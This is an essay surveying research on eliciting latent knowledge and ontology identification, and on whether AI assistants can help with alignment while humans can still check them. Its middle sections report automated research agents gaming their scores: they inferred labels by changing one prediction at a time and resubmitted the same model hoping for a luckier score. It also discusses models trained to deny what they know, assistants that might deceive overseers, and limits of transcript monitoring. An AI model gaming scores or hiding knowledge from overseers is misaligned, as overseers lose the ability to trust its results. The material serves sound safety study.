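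Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer has to choose which facts to explain. It now hopes for a single explanation of the whole network, with roughly a trillion parameters for a trillion-parameter network. This answers part of Matolcsi's objection, but an explanation of modest size can still take a lot of compute to find. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation* describes ARC's target as learning the explanation during training, on the same compute budget as training. If that means using the same amount again, the total in the example would be 200, over the budget of 110 but far below 600.

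Christiano thinks this will probably not work. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His main reason for optimism is that, in the history of mathematics, people have discovered thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex phenomena, and it is unclear whether the pattern will hold for them.

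A commenter thought the bet amounted to P = NP, the widely doubted claim that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Christiano agreed that the bet might fail but denied the connection. The bet does seem narrower than P = NP, since it covers only behaviour that a feasible search has already found.

Even if this succeeded, people would still have no way to point to the diamond. Christiano has some ideas about defining it as the cause of certain regularities in what we observe, but he calls them "far from a complete story". Similarly, he expects an explanation of a chess program to help predict how often it wins, but not to teach a person the rules of chess. ARC's question about how people would recognise the right correspondence is still open more than four years after the report.

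### From possible to likely

The breaker has an easier job than the builder, because whenever the builder asks whether people could learn some missing fact from a particular experiment, the breaker can say no. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might still show that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, which would defeat the counterexample. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an outside summary of the report, warns that many of ARC's objections will seem speculative or even bizarre. ARC accepts this because it wants methods that work however an AI system turns out to think. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that such a method exists for eliciting latent knowledge.

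Little direct evidence shows how often the counterexamples would apply. Christiano and colleagues think that if an AI system replaced our physics with a deeper theory, science would have an unusually good chance of beating gradient descent, because people could track how the new structures make up the old ones. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero learned some of its ideas from a few puzzles, using a tiny fraction of the resources needed to train it, but the researchers had selected those ideas for being teachable. But Christiano says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks by its own standard. That is evidence that explanations are hard to find now, but it doesn't show how many resources they would take once people knew how to look for them.

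The argument also depends heavily on the budget. ARC insists that the extra cost be small because it worries that if the most effective systems choose incomprehensible plans, someone will have a strong incentive to build them without paying for explanations. That is a reasonable worry about competing companies, but it is weaker if governments require explanations or the leading laboratories agree to pay for them. A laboratory that could spend 600 units would have the explanations it needed.

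Honest assistants would also limit the damage. If they had explained only 2% of what the predictor knew, they could probably tell that a lot was missing, because the predictor would still forecast the footage better than people could with the assistants' explanations. If asked whether an elaborate plan would keep the diamond safe, they would say they didn't know. The owners could then reject the plan and settle for a less effective vault that they understood. A defender of deferral can therefore accept both of ARC's counterexamples and still rely on assistants, but would need a way to stop everyone else from running the cheaper system against their assistants' advice.

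## Is there a period when AI can help and its help can still be checked?

Deferral works only if assistants become useful for concept translation while people can still check their work. The *help threshold* is the ability an AI system needs before it can help translate another system's concepts into ours. The *checking threshold* is the ability at which a system's concepts become too advanced for people to check. If the help threshold comes well before the checking threshold, there is a period in which people can use assistants and catch their mistakes. If it comes later, the first assistant able to help will produce translations that nobody can check.

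A laboratory can keep using an older assistant after it has built a stronger system, so the assistant never has to cross the checking threshold. But this doesn't extend the period forever, because once the system under study has crossed the threshold, people may be unable to check even a familiar assistant's account of it.

### Abilities that arrive at different times

AI systems don't gain all their abilities at once. KataGo was superhuman at Go while it misjudged circular groups, and an assistant could be excellent at running probes long before it can judge whether a translation captures what people mean by consent. A system's concepts for proteins may become too advanced for people to check while its concepts for furniture stay familiar. Both thresholds therefore come at different times for different concepts. The table illustrates this with invented dates, in years from now.

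| Concept | Assistants can help from | People can check until | Usable period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the diamond is | Year 1 | Year 5 | 4 years |
| Whether a protein is harmful | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year |
| Whether a person is content | Year 4 | Year 2 | None |

There is no period when assistants can help with contentment and people can still check that help. The averages suggest a usable period of one year, since assistants can help from year 2.3 and people can check until year 3.3, but a system that looks after people would need contentment as well as the other two concepts.

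### Where people expect the thresholds to fall

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, was fairly hopeful about this when he led a team at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger describes Olah's view in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), but warns that the post is Hubinger's own interpretation. Very simple models are easy to understand, while larger ones are confusing. Olah's theory is that these larger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled substitutes, and that even more capable models have clearer concepts. For example, he found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue up to about human-level performance, after which models' concepts would stay clear but become quite alien.

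If he is right, assistants of roughly human ability should be unusually easy to inspect, and the checking threshold lies above that level. In chess, it may lie well above it, since AlphaZero's network became easier to interpret in human terms over much of its training. Hubinger adds that interpretability might never decline if the people inspecting a model had enough help from AI. That would raise the checking threshold, but only as far as people could rely on the help.

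ARC fears that methods which work on systems of about human ability will fail soon after systems pass that level. Its comparison of the direct translator and the human simulator suggests how this could happen. Suppose a human simulator always takes 1,000 units of complexity, while a direct translator takes 300 for a human-level predictor and twice as much for each new generation. The direct translator is simpler at 300 and 600 units, but once it takes 1,200, training may start to produce the human simulator instead. People's tests would not reveal the change, because a reporter that scored 99% before it would still score 99% afterwards.

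Yudkowsky believes that a system able to do this work would already be dangerous. One reason to think so is that an assistant would need to reason well about how AI systems work and what their overseers will believe, and those abilities would also help it deceive people. If he is right, the assistant might endanger people even if they can check every translation it writes. Current agents already do some useful alignment research, but mostly the parts that people can measure, so they are weak evidence about assistants that could do the rest.

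A commenter on *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* imagined an organisation of fast AI geniuses, which would avoid the checking threshold altogether. The commenter thinks it would be much easier to control than a superintelligence, and might be powerful enough to carry humanity through to a time when people could think carefully about their future. This plan can work only if human-level AI researchers are sufficient for the work and laboratories stop at that level for a while.

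### Agents that raise a score

The best results so far come from problems that a computer can mark. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied, of training a strong model on a weaker one's labels. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

score = (s − w) / (c − w)

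Here w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s is its accuracy after training with the new method. If w were 60% and c were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

In the study's main comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced the result in April.

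The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which gave them many chances to get lucky. Their best idea also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect they implemented it poorly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents started with.

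The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had foreseen. For example, an agent could change a single prediction, see whether its score rose, and so work out the correct label.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more detail about the agents that worked on ten familiar faults in small models. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But on three of the seven faults in this comparison, no human idea scored above zero, because an idea that damaged the model's general abilities counted as zero.

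In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Of these studies, this trial comes closest to an assistant helping to align its own successor. But it covers only faults that people already know how to measure, and Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no target to work towards when a fault has no benchmark.

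Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, though the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The two studies differ on how much guidance agents need. Wen's agents made much faster progress when each began with a different research direction. Without different starting directions, they soon settled on the same few ideas. Chen's agents did about equally well with or without an idea from a human researcher. In both studies, however, people chose the problem and defined success. People also did this for the agent in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which was built to reduce faults such as sycophancy and political bias with minimal human help.

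### Two rejected papers

Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to AI models, and extra money for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference. They rejected both, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

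The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the trial, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering had predicted that the agents would hit errors they could not resolve, so even people who study these systems were too pessimistic about the engineering.

The agents failed at judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors', but the agents dropped these ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned to explore for at least 36 hours but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers had serious faults, including many that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000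 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the project's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they plan to try newer models.

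### How laboratories measure automation

According to Anthropic's own figures, which Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

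According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude investigate how much of each kind of work AI was doing. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the ratings. The 26% figure therefore rests partly on Claude's assessment of its own contribution. Surveying staff is not an easy alternative, since *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, cites earlier evidence that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

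OpenAI has advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the smaller model's 81-page safety document does not mention this contribution.

These measures show how much work AI does, and most of that work may be ordinary engineering. An assistant could lead 90% of a laboratory's tasks and still be no help in deciding what makes a translation correct.

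### Did any of this work translate concepts?

Chen's agents changed how models behave, and they could succeed without finding out how the models represent deception or anything else.

One of the methods from Wen's agents comes closer, because it in effect locates a concept inside a stronger system with help from an unreliable judge. It searches the strong model's activations for a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, without correct labels. The direction must give consistent answers, so that if it ranks answer A above answer B, it still does when their order is reversed. The search doesn't show which end of the direction means "right", so the agent chose the end that agreed with the weak model on most examples. This method scored 0.93.

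It worked partly because the weak model was right more often than not. In the SmartVault, the method would have no obvious way to distinguish a direction for "the diamond is in the vault" from one for "a person would believe that the diamond is in the vault", since both would give consistent answers. Wen's agents could also check their results against correct labels through the scoring system, but nobody will have those labels for a theft that fooled everyone.

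In one of the rejected papers, the agent had to design a way to detect when a model for tabular data is working on data unlike its training data. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap", and the agent's own AI reviewer had raised a similar objection. Such a leap would be a problem in a translator, because an assistant that reasoned this way about the Othello network might have tried a few probes for black and white discs and wrongly reported that the network had no simple representation of the board.

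The automated interpretability research is better evidence about the help threshold because it deals with concepts directly. Together with these studies, it suggests that assistants can already run the experiments and search through many candidate translations. They are much less reliable at deciding when a search has failed or whether they are searching for the right thing. People can make these judgements for now, as long as they can follow what the assistants have done.

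### Signs that checking is falling behind

People already struggle to follow automated research, even though its concepts are mostly familiar. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, written in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often formed mistaken impressions. Sometimes the agents misunderstood the point of the task or cheated openly to raise the score.

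Anthropic has so many agents at work that people can read very little of what they do. Raj reports that automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. That may be enough to catch the most obvious misconduct if the monitoring selects the right transcripts, but a person would see a subtle mistranslation only if the monitoring detected it first.

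Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people and other models can check it for signs of trouble. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, which weakens this way of checking. The difficulty isn't evidence that Astra uses concepts people lack, because a model could reason in ordinary concepts and write less of its reasoning down.

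Some evidence points in the other direction. Wen and colleagues call a few of their agents' ideas "alien", but they could still understand all of them, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if laboratories reward agents only for results, and they suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow. Chen's agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw its score, and another model compared the paper with the code.

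These observations concern the amount of work and how clearly agents present it, so they are weak evidence about when AI systems will use concepts that people can't understand. A more direct test could adapt an experiment proposed in *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, which would give safety researchers faulty AI research without telling them about the faults and count how many they found. If they missed fairly simple faults, they couldn't be expected to find subtle ones. The author now thinks the experiment mostly doesn't work as designed, but that something similar might. A version for this problem could use translations with planted errors and repeat the test on each new generation of models. A falling detection rate would be a warning that the checking threshold was near, though only for errors that somebody knew how to plant.

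*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also calls for laboratories to measure whether oversight keeps pace as AI takes over more of the research. Most data available now measures what AI can do.

### How long might the period last?

There is no measured distance between the two thresholds, but a calculation shows how much the answer depends on the pace of progress. One common measure of ability is *task length*, the time a person would need for the longest tasks that a system can complete reliably. If the help threshold lies at task length L₁, the checking threshold lies at L₂, and task length doubles every d months, then

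length of the period = d × log₂(L₂ / L₁)

Suppose assistants become useful when they can do 10-hour tasks, and humans can no longer check their work when they can do 160-hour tasks. Task length must double four times to get from one point to the other. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that task length has been doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The table shows how long the period of useful, checkable help would last at each rate.

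| Distance between thresholds | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 2 doublings | 14 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 4 doublings | 28 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 8 doublings | 56 months | 32 months | 23 months |

No evidence shows that differences between AI concepts and ours grow with task length. A system might learn to do month-long tasks by making fewer careless mistakes, without changing its concepts. Or it might acquire alien concepts in one field without becoming able to do longer tasks, as happened with an orbit model that couldn't do any long task. The calculation also assumes that the help threshold comes first. If it doesn't, L₂ is smaller than L₁, the logarithm is negative, and there is no period to measure.

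The doubling time may also shrink if assistants speed up AI development. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, four doublings would take about 11 months (4 + 3 + 2.25 + 1.7), compared with 16 at a steady rate.

How much research fits into the period depends on the slowest step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If assistants do a share p of the work s times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

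1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If checking makes up 20% of a translation project and assistants do everything else 100 times faster, the project goes 4.8 times faster, and 12 months of work equals nearly five years of ordinary research. Assistants that work 1,000 times faster raise the overall speedup only to 5.0. If checking makes up half of the project, it goes at most twice as fast, however fast the assistants are. The organisation of fast AI geniuses would therefore achieve much less than its speed suggests if people had to check its work, and checking probably takes up a large share of the time in translation.

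Some experiments are slow as well. Chen's agents could try about 150 methods for one fault because each took half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect that harder faults may show up only after a model has worked for days. They expect that alignment may then progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. If each trial took three days, 150 trials on five machines would take 90 days, and a laboratory could run only four such searches a year.

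### What a slower pace would change

Slower AI development would lengthen the period without changing the distance between the thresholds. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development. The Next Web describes a related call from the company for a global, externally verifiable mechanism to slow or temporarily pause it.

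How much a pause helps deferral depends heavily on its timing. A six-month pause between the thresholds would extend the 12-month period by half and the 28-month period by about a fifth. A pause before the help threshold would give human researchers more time but no capable assistants. If the pause came after the checking threshold, capable assistants would be available, but people would have to rely on older systems whose concepts they could still check. Nobody can say where either threshold lies, so a government or laboratory that waited for clear evidence that checking had failed would probably pause too late.

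The effect of a pause also depends on what it stops. If laboratories stopped training more capable models but let existing ones continue alignment research, AI assistants could keep helping without models getting closer to the checking threshold. The assistants would need a fair share of computing power. Raj reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, though the company cautions that safety research often needs less computing power than training does. A pause that also switched off the assistants would give people more time to think, but they would have to do the research themselves.

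## What groundwork can be done before assistants take over?

Before assistants can take over, researchers can pursue work that would give them a clearer task or give people better ways to check their results. Work that assistants could later do just as well themselves can wait.

### Concepts that two agents are bound to share

Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's. Their theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may explain what they see with different *latents*, which are variables that an agent infers without observing them directly. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

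- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part of the world is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. Measuring any small region gives roughly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the movements of atoms in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant one.

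Bob's latent can be any latent that meets the mediation condition. The theorem is that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it is something X₁ and X₂ have in common, and everything they have in common must pass through Bob's latent, so Bob's must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each of them alone if it is to be recoverable from whatever Bob uses.

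If Alice is a person and Bob is a superhuman system, Alice can check whether her concept is natural without looking inside Bob, even before he exists. This counts against the premise that anyone working on the mapping now must guess at ontologies nobody has seen.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real concepts usually meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error with conditional entropy, H(A | B), the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains after learning B. In their example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times and then 1,000 more times. The coin's bias is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

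Suppose Bob explains the flips by the coin's bias. This meets the mediation condition exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. Alice uses a cruder concept, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines this exactly. The second nearly always does too, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so only about 6% of coins are close enough to 0.5 to leave much uncertainty, and for those it is around 1 bit.

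If ε₁ is the error in mediation and ε₂ the error in redundancy, the theorem gives

H(Alice's concept | Bob's concept) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂ = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Someone who knew nothing about the coin would have about 1 bit of uncertainty, so Bob can infer most of what Alice means from the bias. The translation doesn't work in reverse. If Alice reports more heads, Bob can't tell whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9, because her concept leaves out much of what the two batches have in common. The bias itself is closer to a natural latent, since both batches give about the same estimate of it.

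### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation could be very long, and someone would still have to find it in the network. The approximate version also does not rule out the problem in ARC's report. Let X₁ be the SmartVault's footage and X₂ the reading of a scale under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is missing one time in 1,000 when the footage shows it, and the scale is about as reliable and fails independently. The footage then leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so "the diamond is in the vault" looks like an excellent natural latent. But Bob may use the footage itself as his latent. A translation based on it would be right 99.9% of the time when the footage shows the diamond, but wrong in every theft with a rigged camera.

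Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and near agreement is not enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies the message perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message, and Bob's is empty.

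One commenter doubts that this is a fault, since a single clever experiment can decide between two theories of the brain and change the concepts researchers use. That seems right for scientists, but it weakens the hope that a person and a superhuman predictor will share concepts because they mostly expect the same things. One way of constructing the latents partly remedies this by keeping what they imply about the world close when the predictions are close, though the proven bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

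Assistants could probably do much of the remaining mathematics. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months trying to prove that a looser definition of natural latents, which allows for random noise, implies the stricter one. They announced a proof, then found an invalid step they couldn't repair, and finding a new proof took another year. An assistant with a proof checker might have caught the mistake early. It is less clear that an assistant could decide which conditions are worth proving theorems about, or whether a concept such as contentment comes close to meeting them.

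### Organising a library of concepts

A natural latent is a single concept, but people use many concepts that build on each other. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, deals with systems of concepts. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* by comparing an ontology to the notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once. The clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the best set of notebooks is the one that gives the clerk the least to carry.

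Suppose questions about fluids and questions about animal populations both need the same 10 pages on differential equations, and each also needs 5 pages of its own.

| Library | Pages fetched for one question | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| Two notebooks that each repeat the shared pages | 15 | 30 |
| One notebook with everything | 20 | 20 |
| A shared notebook and two short ones | 15 | 20 |

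The library with a shared notebook is never worse than the others, and it is the only one in which differential equations are a separate concept. In the formal theory, latents take the place of notebooks. The score for a set of questions is the sum of H(latent | more general latents above it) over every latent that helps to answer any of the questions. This sum can't be lower than the entropy of the answers, and a condensation is *perfect* if the sum equals that entropy for every set of questions.

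Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same questions match, in the sense that each agent's version of a concept, taken together with all the more general concepts above it, determines the other's. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case. It also explains that a good condensation is possible when one or a few observations can pin down each concept accurately. For example, if points on a plane fall into four clusters, a single point gives a fairly good idea of where its cluster is. On this view, a diamond's presence is a promising concept because many observations reveal it, while a single remark or facial expression reveals little about whether a person is content.

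The theory is young, and its best examples are artificial. *Research directions in condensation*, a survey of open problems, works through a case where the hidden concepts are the biases of dice and each observation is the sum of a few rolls. The survey calls for more natural cases, but gives reasons to think that many of them, such as the colours at different points of a visual scene, will not fit the theory's strict definition. A tree and one of its branches, for example, are too close in scale for the theory to separate cleanly. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to apply the theory to a system that predicts camera footage.

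Weaker results might be good enough. In one example from the survey, two agents describe the same random walk but divide it at different moments, so their concepts don't correspond one to one. But a few of one agent's concepts nearly determine each of the other's. Human translators are used to this, since they often have to translate a single word as a phrase.

Demski also points out that condensation ignores how much computation is needed, and that fetching notebooks by tag is an artificial model of thought. When a commenter asked why the theory gives any hope for interpretability, part of the answer was that Eisenstat proves that, under some conditions, different minds will organise a problem in similar ways. The commenter then asked how strong that evidence is, and was pessimistic about mathematical theories of alignment in general, because they tend to need questionable assumptions and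 leave out factors as important as the amount of computation required.

Researchers could also condense a network's activations into features, as Demski suggests. Assistants could do this later at least as well as people can now, and they would have better networks to try it on.

### What makes a translation correct

If an assistant proposes a translation, people need a standard to judge it by. Causal abstraction is the best-developed candidate. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as relating two causal models. The low-level model is the neural network, and the high-level model is a hypothesis, in human terms, about what the network computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory and uses it to describe many existing interpretability methods in the same terms, including sparse autoencoders and methods that steer a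 model by changing its activations.

In simplified form, the definition goes as follows. Let τ be a map from states of the network to states of the human model, and let ω match each permitted change i in the network with a change ω(i) in the human model. The human model is an abstraction of the network if, for every such i,

τ(network after i) = human model after ω(i)

In other words, changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change. De Blanc similarly required his old and new models to simulate each other.

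According to *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), the early theory for neural networks focused on *interchange interventions*. Researchers run the network on a base case, but set one feature to its value from another case, called the source, and check whether the output changes as the human model predicts. Huang and colleagues did this when they replaced the neurons' values for one year with their values for another.

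In the earlier example, an assistant says that feature F in the SmartVault's predictor stands for the diamond's location, and a sceptic says it stands for whatever the camera shows. Suppose the footage shows the diamond if it is there or if someone has rigged the camera. The table gives the footage each expects after a swap.

| Base case | Source of F's value | Expected if F is the location | Expected if F is the camera image |
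|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, honest camera | Diamond gone, honest camera | Empty vault | Empty vault |
| Diamond present, honest camera | Diamond gone, rigged camera | Empty vault | Diamond |
| Diamond gone, rigged camera | Diamond gone, honest camera | Diamond | Empty vault |

The diamond can be present or gone, and the camera can be rigged or not, which makes four cases and 16 pairs of base and source. If the sceptic is right, the assistant's claim will still predict the footage correctly in 12 of the 16 pairs. If the researchers test only cases where the camera is not rigged, they will have just four pairs. The claim will be correct in all four, so they will have no reason to doubt it.

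As with the earlier rigged-camera experiment, this works only for kinds of tampering that people know about and can stage. Large networks also match human models only approximately, and a 99% match could fail in exactly the cases that matter. The map τ also needs some limit, because otherwise it could find the diamond itself, as a probe that is too powerful could.

An assistant could easily run millions of swaps. Writing down the human model and thinking of rival meanings are harder to hand over, because they determine what the swaps test.

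### Explanations written for computers

ARC's search for formal explanations, which it took up after its 2021 report, would rely less on a human model. A toy case shows how such an explanation could help. Suppose a network adds up 40 dice and raises an alarm only if the total is 240. Running the network on a billion random rolls would almost certainly never trigger the alarm. An explanation of how the network works would immediately show that every die must land on six, which has a probability of (1/6)⁴⁰, or about 7 in 10³².

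In the SmartVault, such an explanation might serve as an alarm without anyone having to find the concept of a diamond. Normally, the explanation for why the predictor predicts footage of a diamond involves light reflecting off a real one. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, the predictor predicts the same footage for a different reason, which the usual explanation doesn't cover. Someone would still have to decide which unusual reasons should raise the alarm, since a new light bulb would also change the explanation a little.

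So far, this research has produced conjectures and methods for small problems, but nothing that works on a large network. Matolcsi's 2025 objection about the resources the search would need still stands in part, and in 2026 Christiano himself thought the central bet was more likely to fail than succeed. Assistants might well make faster progress on this research than people, because much of it is mathematics. If they succeeded, the result would be easier to trust than most of their work, provided that people had already agreed on what counts as an explanation.

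### Models that know better than they say

Researchers can also build *test beds*, which are trial cases where they already know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues worried about systems that know things people don't, because nobody can tell whether a method has recovered that knowledge. A test bed imitates this situation using knowledge people do have.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models that answer correctly on ordinary prompts but wrongly in certain marked contexts, so their errors don't come from a lack of knowledge. A probe trained only on ordinary prompts could learn to track either the truth or the model's next answer, because the two coincide there. They differ on marked prompts, much as ARC's two reporters differ when someone rigs the camera. A natural measure of success is how much of the model's accuracy gap between ordinary and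 marked prompts the probe recovers, as in the study of Wen's agents. If the model is right on 95% of ordinary prompts and 5% of marked ones, a probe that is right on 77% of marked prompts has recovered 80% of the gap.

According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover correct answers from a model's activations even when its output was wrong. This is encouraging because it shows that a model can represent the truth in a readable form while outputting something else. But people already knew the correct answer to every question, and the models had learned to be wrong only in a narrow, artificial way.

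Other test beds use models that keep secrets. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Taboo model, which hints at a word without saying it. Neither its prompt nor its training data states the word outright, so a method can't succeed by finding the word there. In this first trial, methods that used the model's internals and methods that didn't could both recover the word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One family wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the most effective techniques relied on writing the start of the model's reply and letting it continue, with no access to its internals.

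That result is useful for auditing language models but provides little evidence about concept translation. Having a model continue a sentence can reveal a secret that the model is able to put into words. It would not help with a concept that has no name, or with a system that gives the answer a person would believe.

*MechELK* (2026) locates features that seem to carry knowledge, intervenes on them to test whether they do, and then steers the model to reveal that knowledge. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. Before relying on a method like this, the diamond's owners would also want to know how often it finds "knowledge" in a model that is simply mistaken.

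### Sensors that all agree

Data sets for *measurement tampering* are closer to the SmartVault. They contain cases where the measurements look good because what people want has happened, and cases where the measurements look good because something has interfered with them. A detector has to tell these cases apart.

Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't help much if thieves can tamper with all of them, just as adding more assistants doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. The sensors all agree whether the diamond is safe or the tampering has succeeded, so a detector needs other evidence, such as the predictor's internal state.

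*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) recommends that people who want to work directly on the problem build better benchmarks or train systems that act, and that people who already work on model internals apply their techniques to it. Much of this work was already possible with the AI systems of 2023. According to the paper, improving the techniques will probably take less background knowledge than building benchmarks, which may require a strong understanding of what the benchmark should measure. If that is right, an assistant could take over improving the techniques fairly early, but it would need good benchmarks from someone else.

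The existing test beds have a large gap, because they don't test whether a method can translate a concept that people lack. They are good for finding out whether a method gets past a misleading output, but the secret word, the user's gender and the answers to the quirky models' questions are all things people have words for. The proposal to change the rules of a game like Minecraft and translate one agent's goals into another's concepts would begin to fill this gap. So would Arbital's toy problem, in which new information changes the agent's model. Both can be done without a powerful AI system and would give assistants something to practise on.

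### Does it help to think about the problem directly?

Some researchers doubt that thinking about ontology identification in its own right is useful. One sceptic, commenting on an essay that called the problem a central obstacle to alignment, compared it to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The sceptic argued that every successful learning method gets round these theorems, but that people who build such methods learn almost nothing from thinking about them.

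The essay accepted that ontology identification could turn out the same way, if ordinary training happened to produce the correct translation. But there is a great deal of evidence that learning works in practice despite the theorems, and its author had seen no such evidence for translation. The essay also allowed that someone might solve the problem while working on something else. They would still have to face an equally difficult problem in some form, so research that assumes the translation away is unlikely to solve it by accident.

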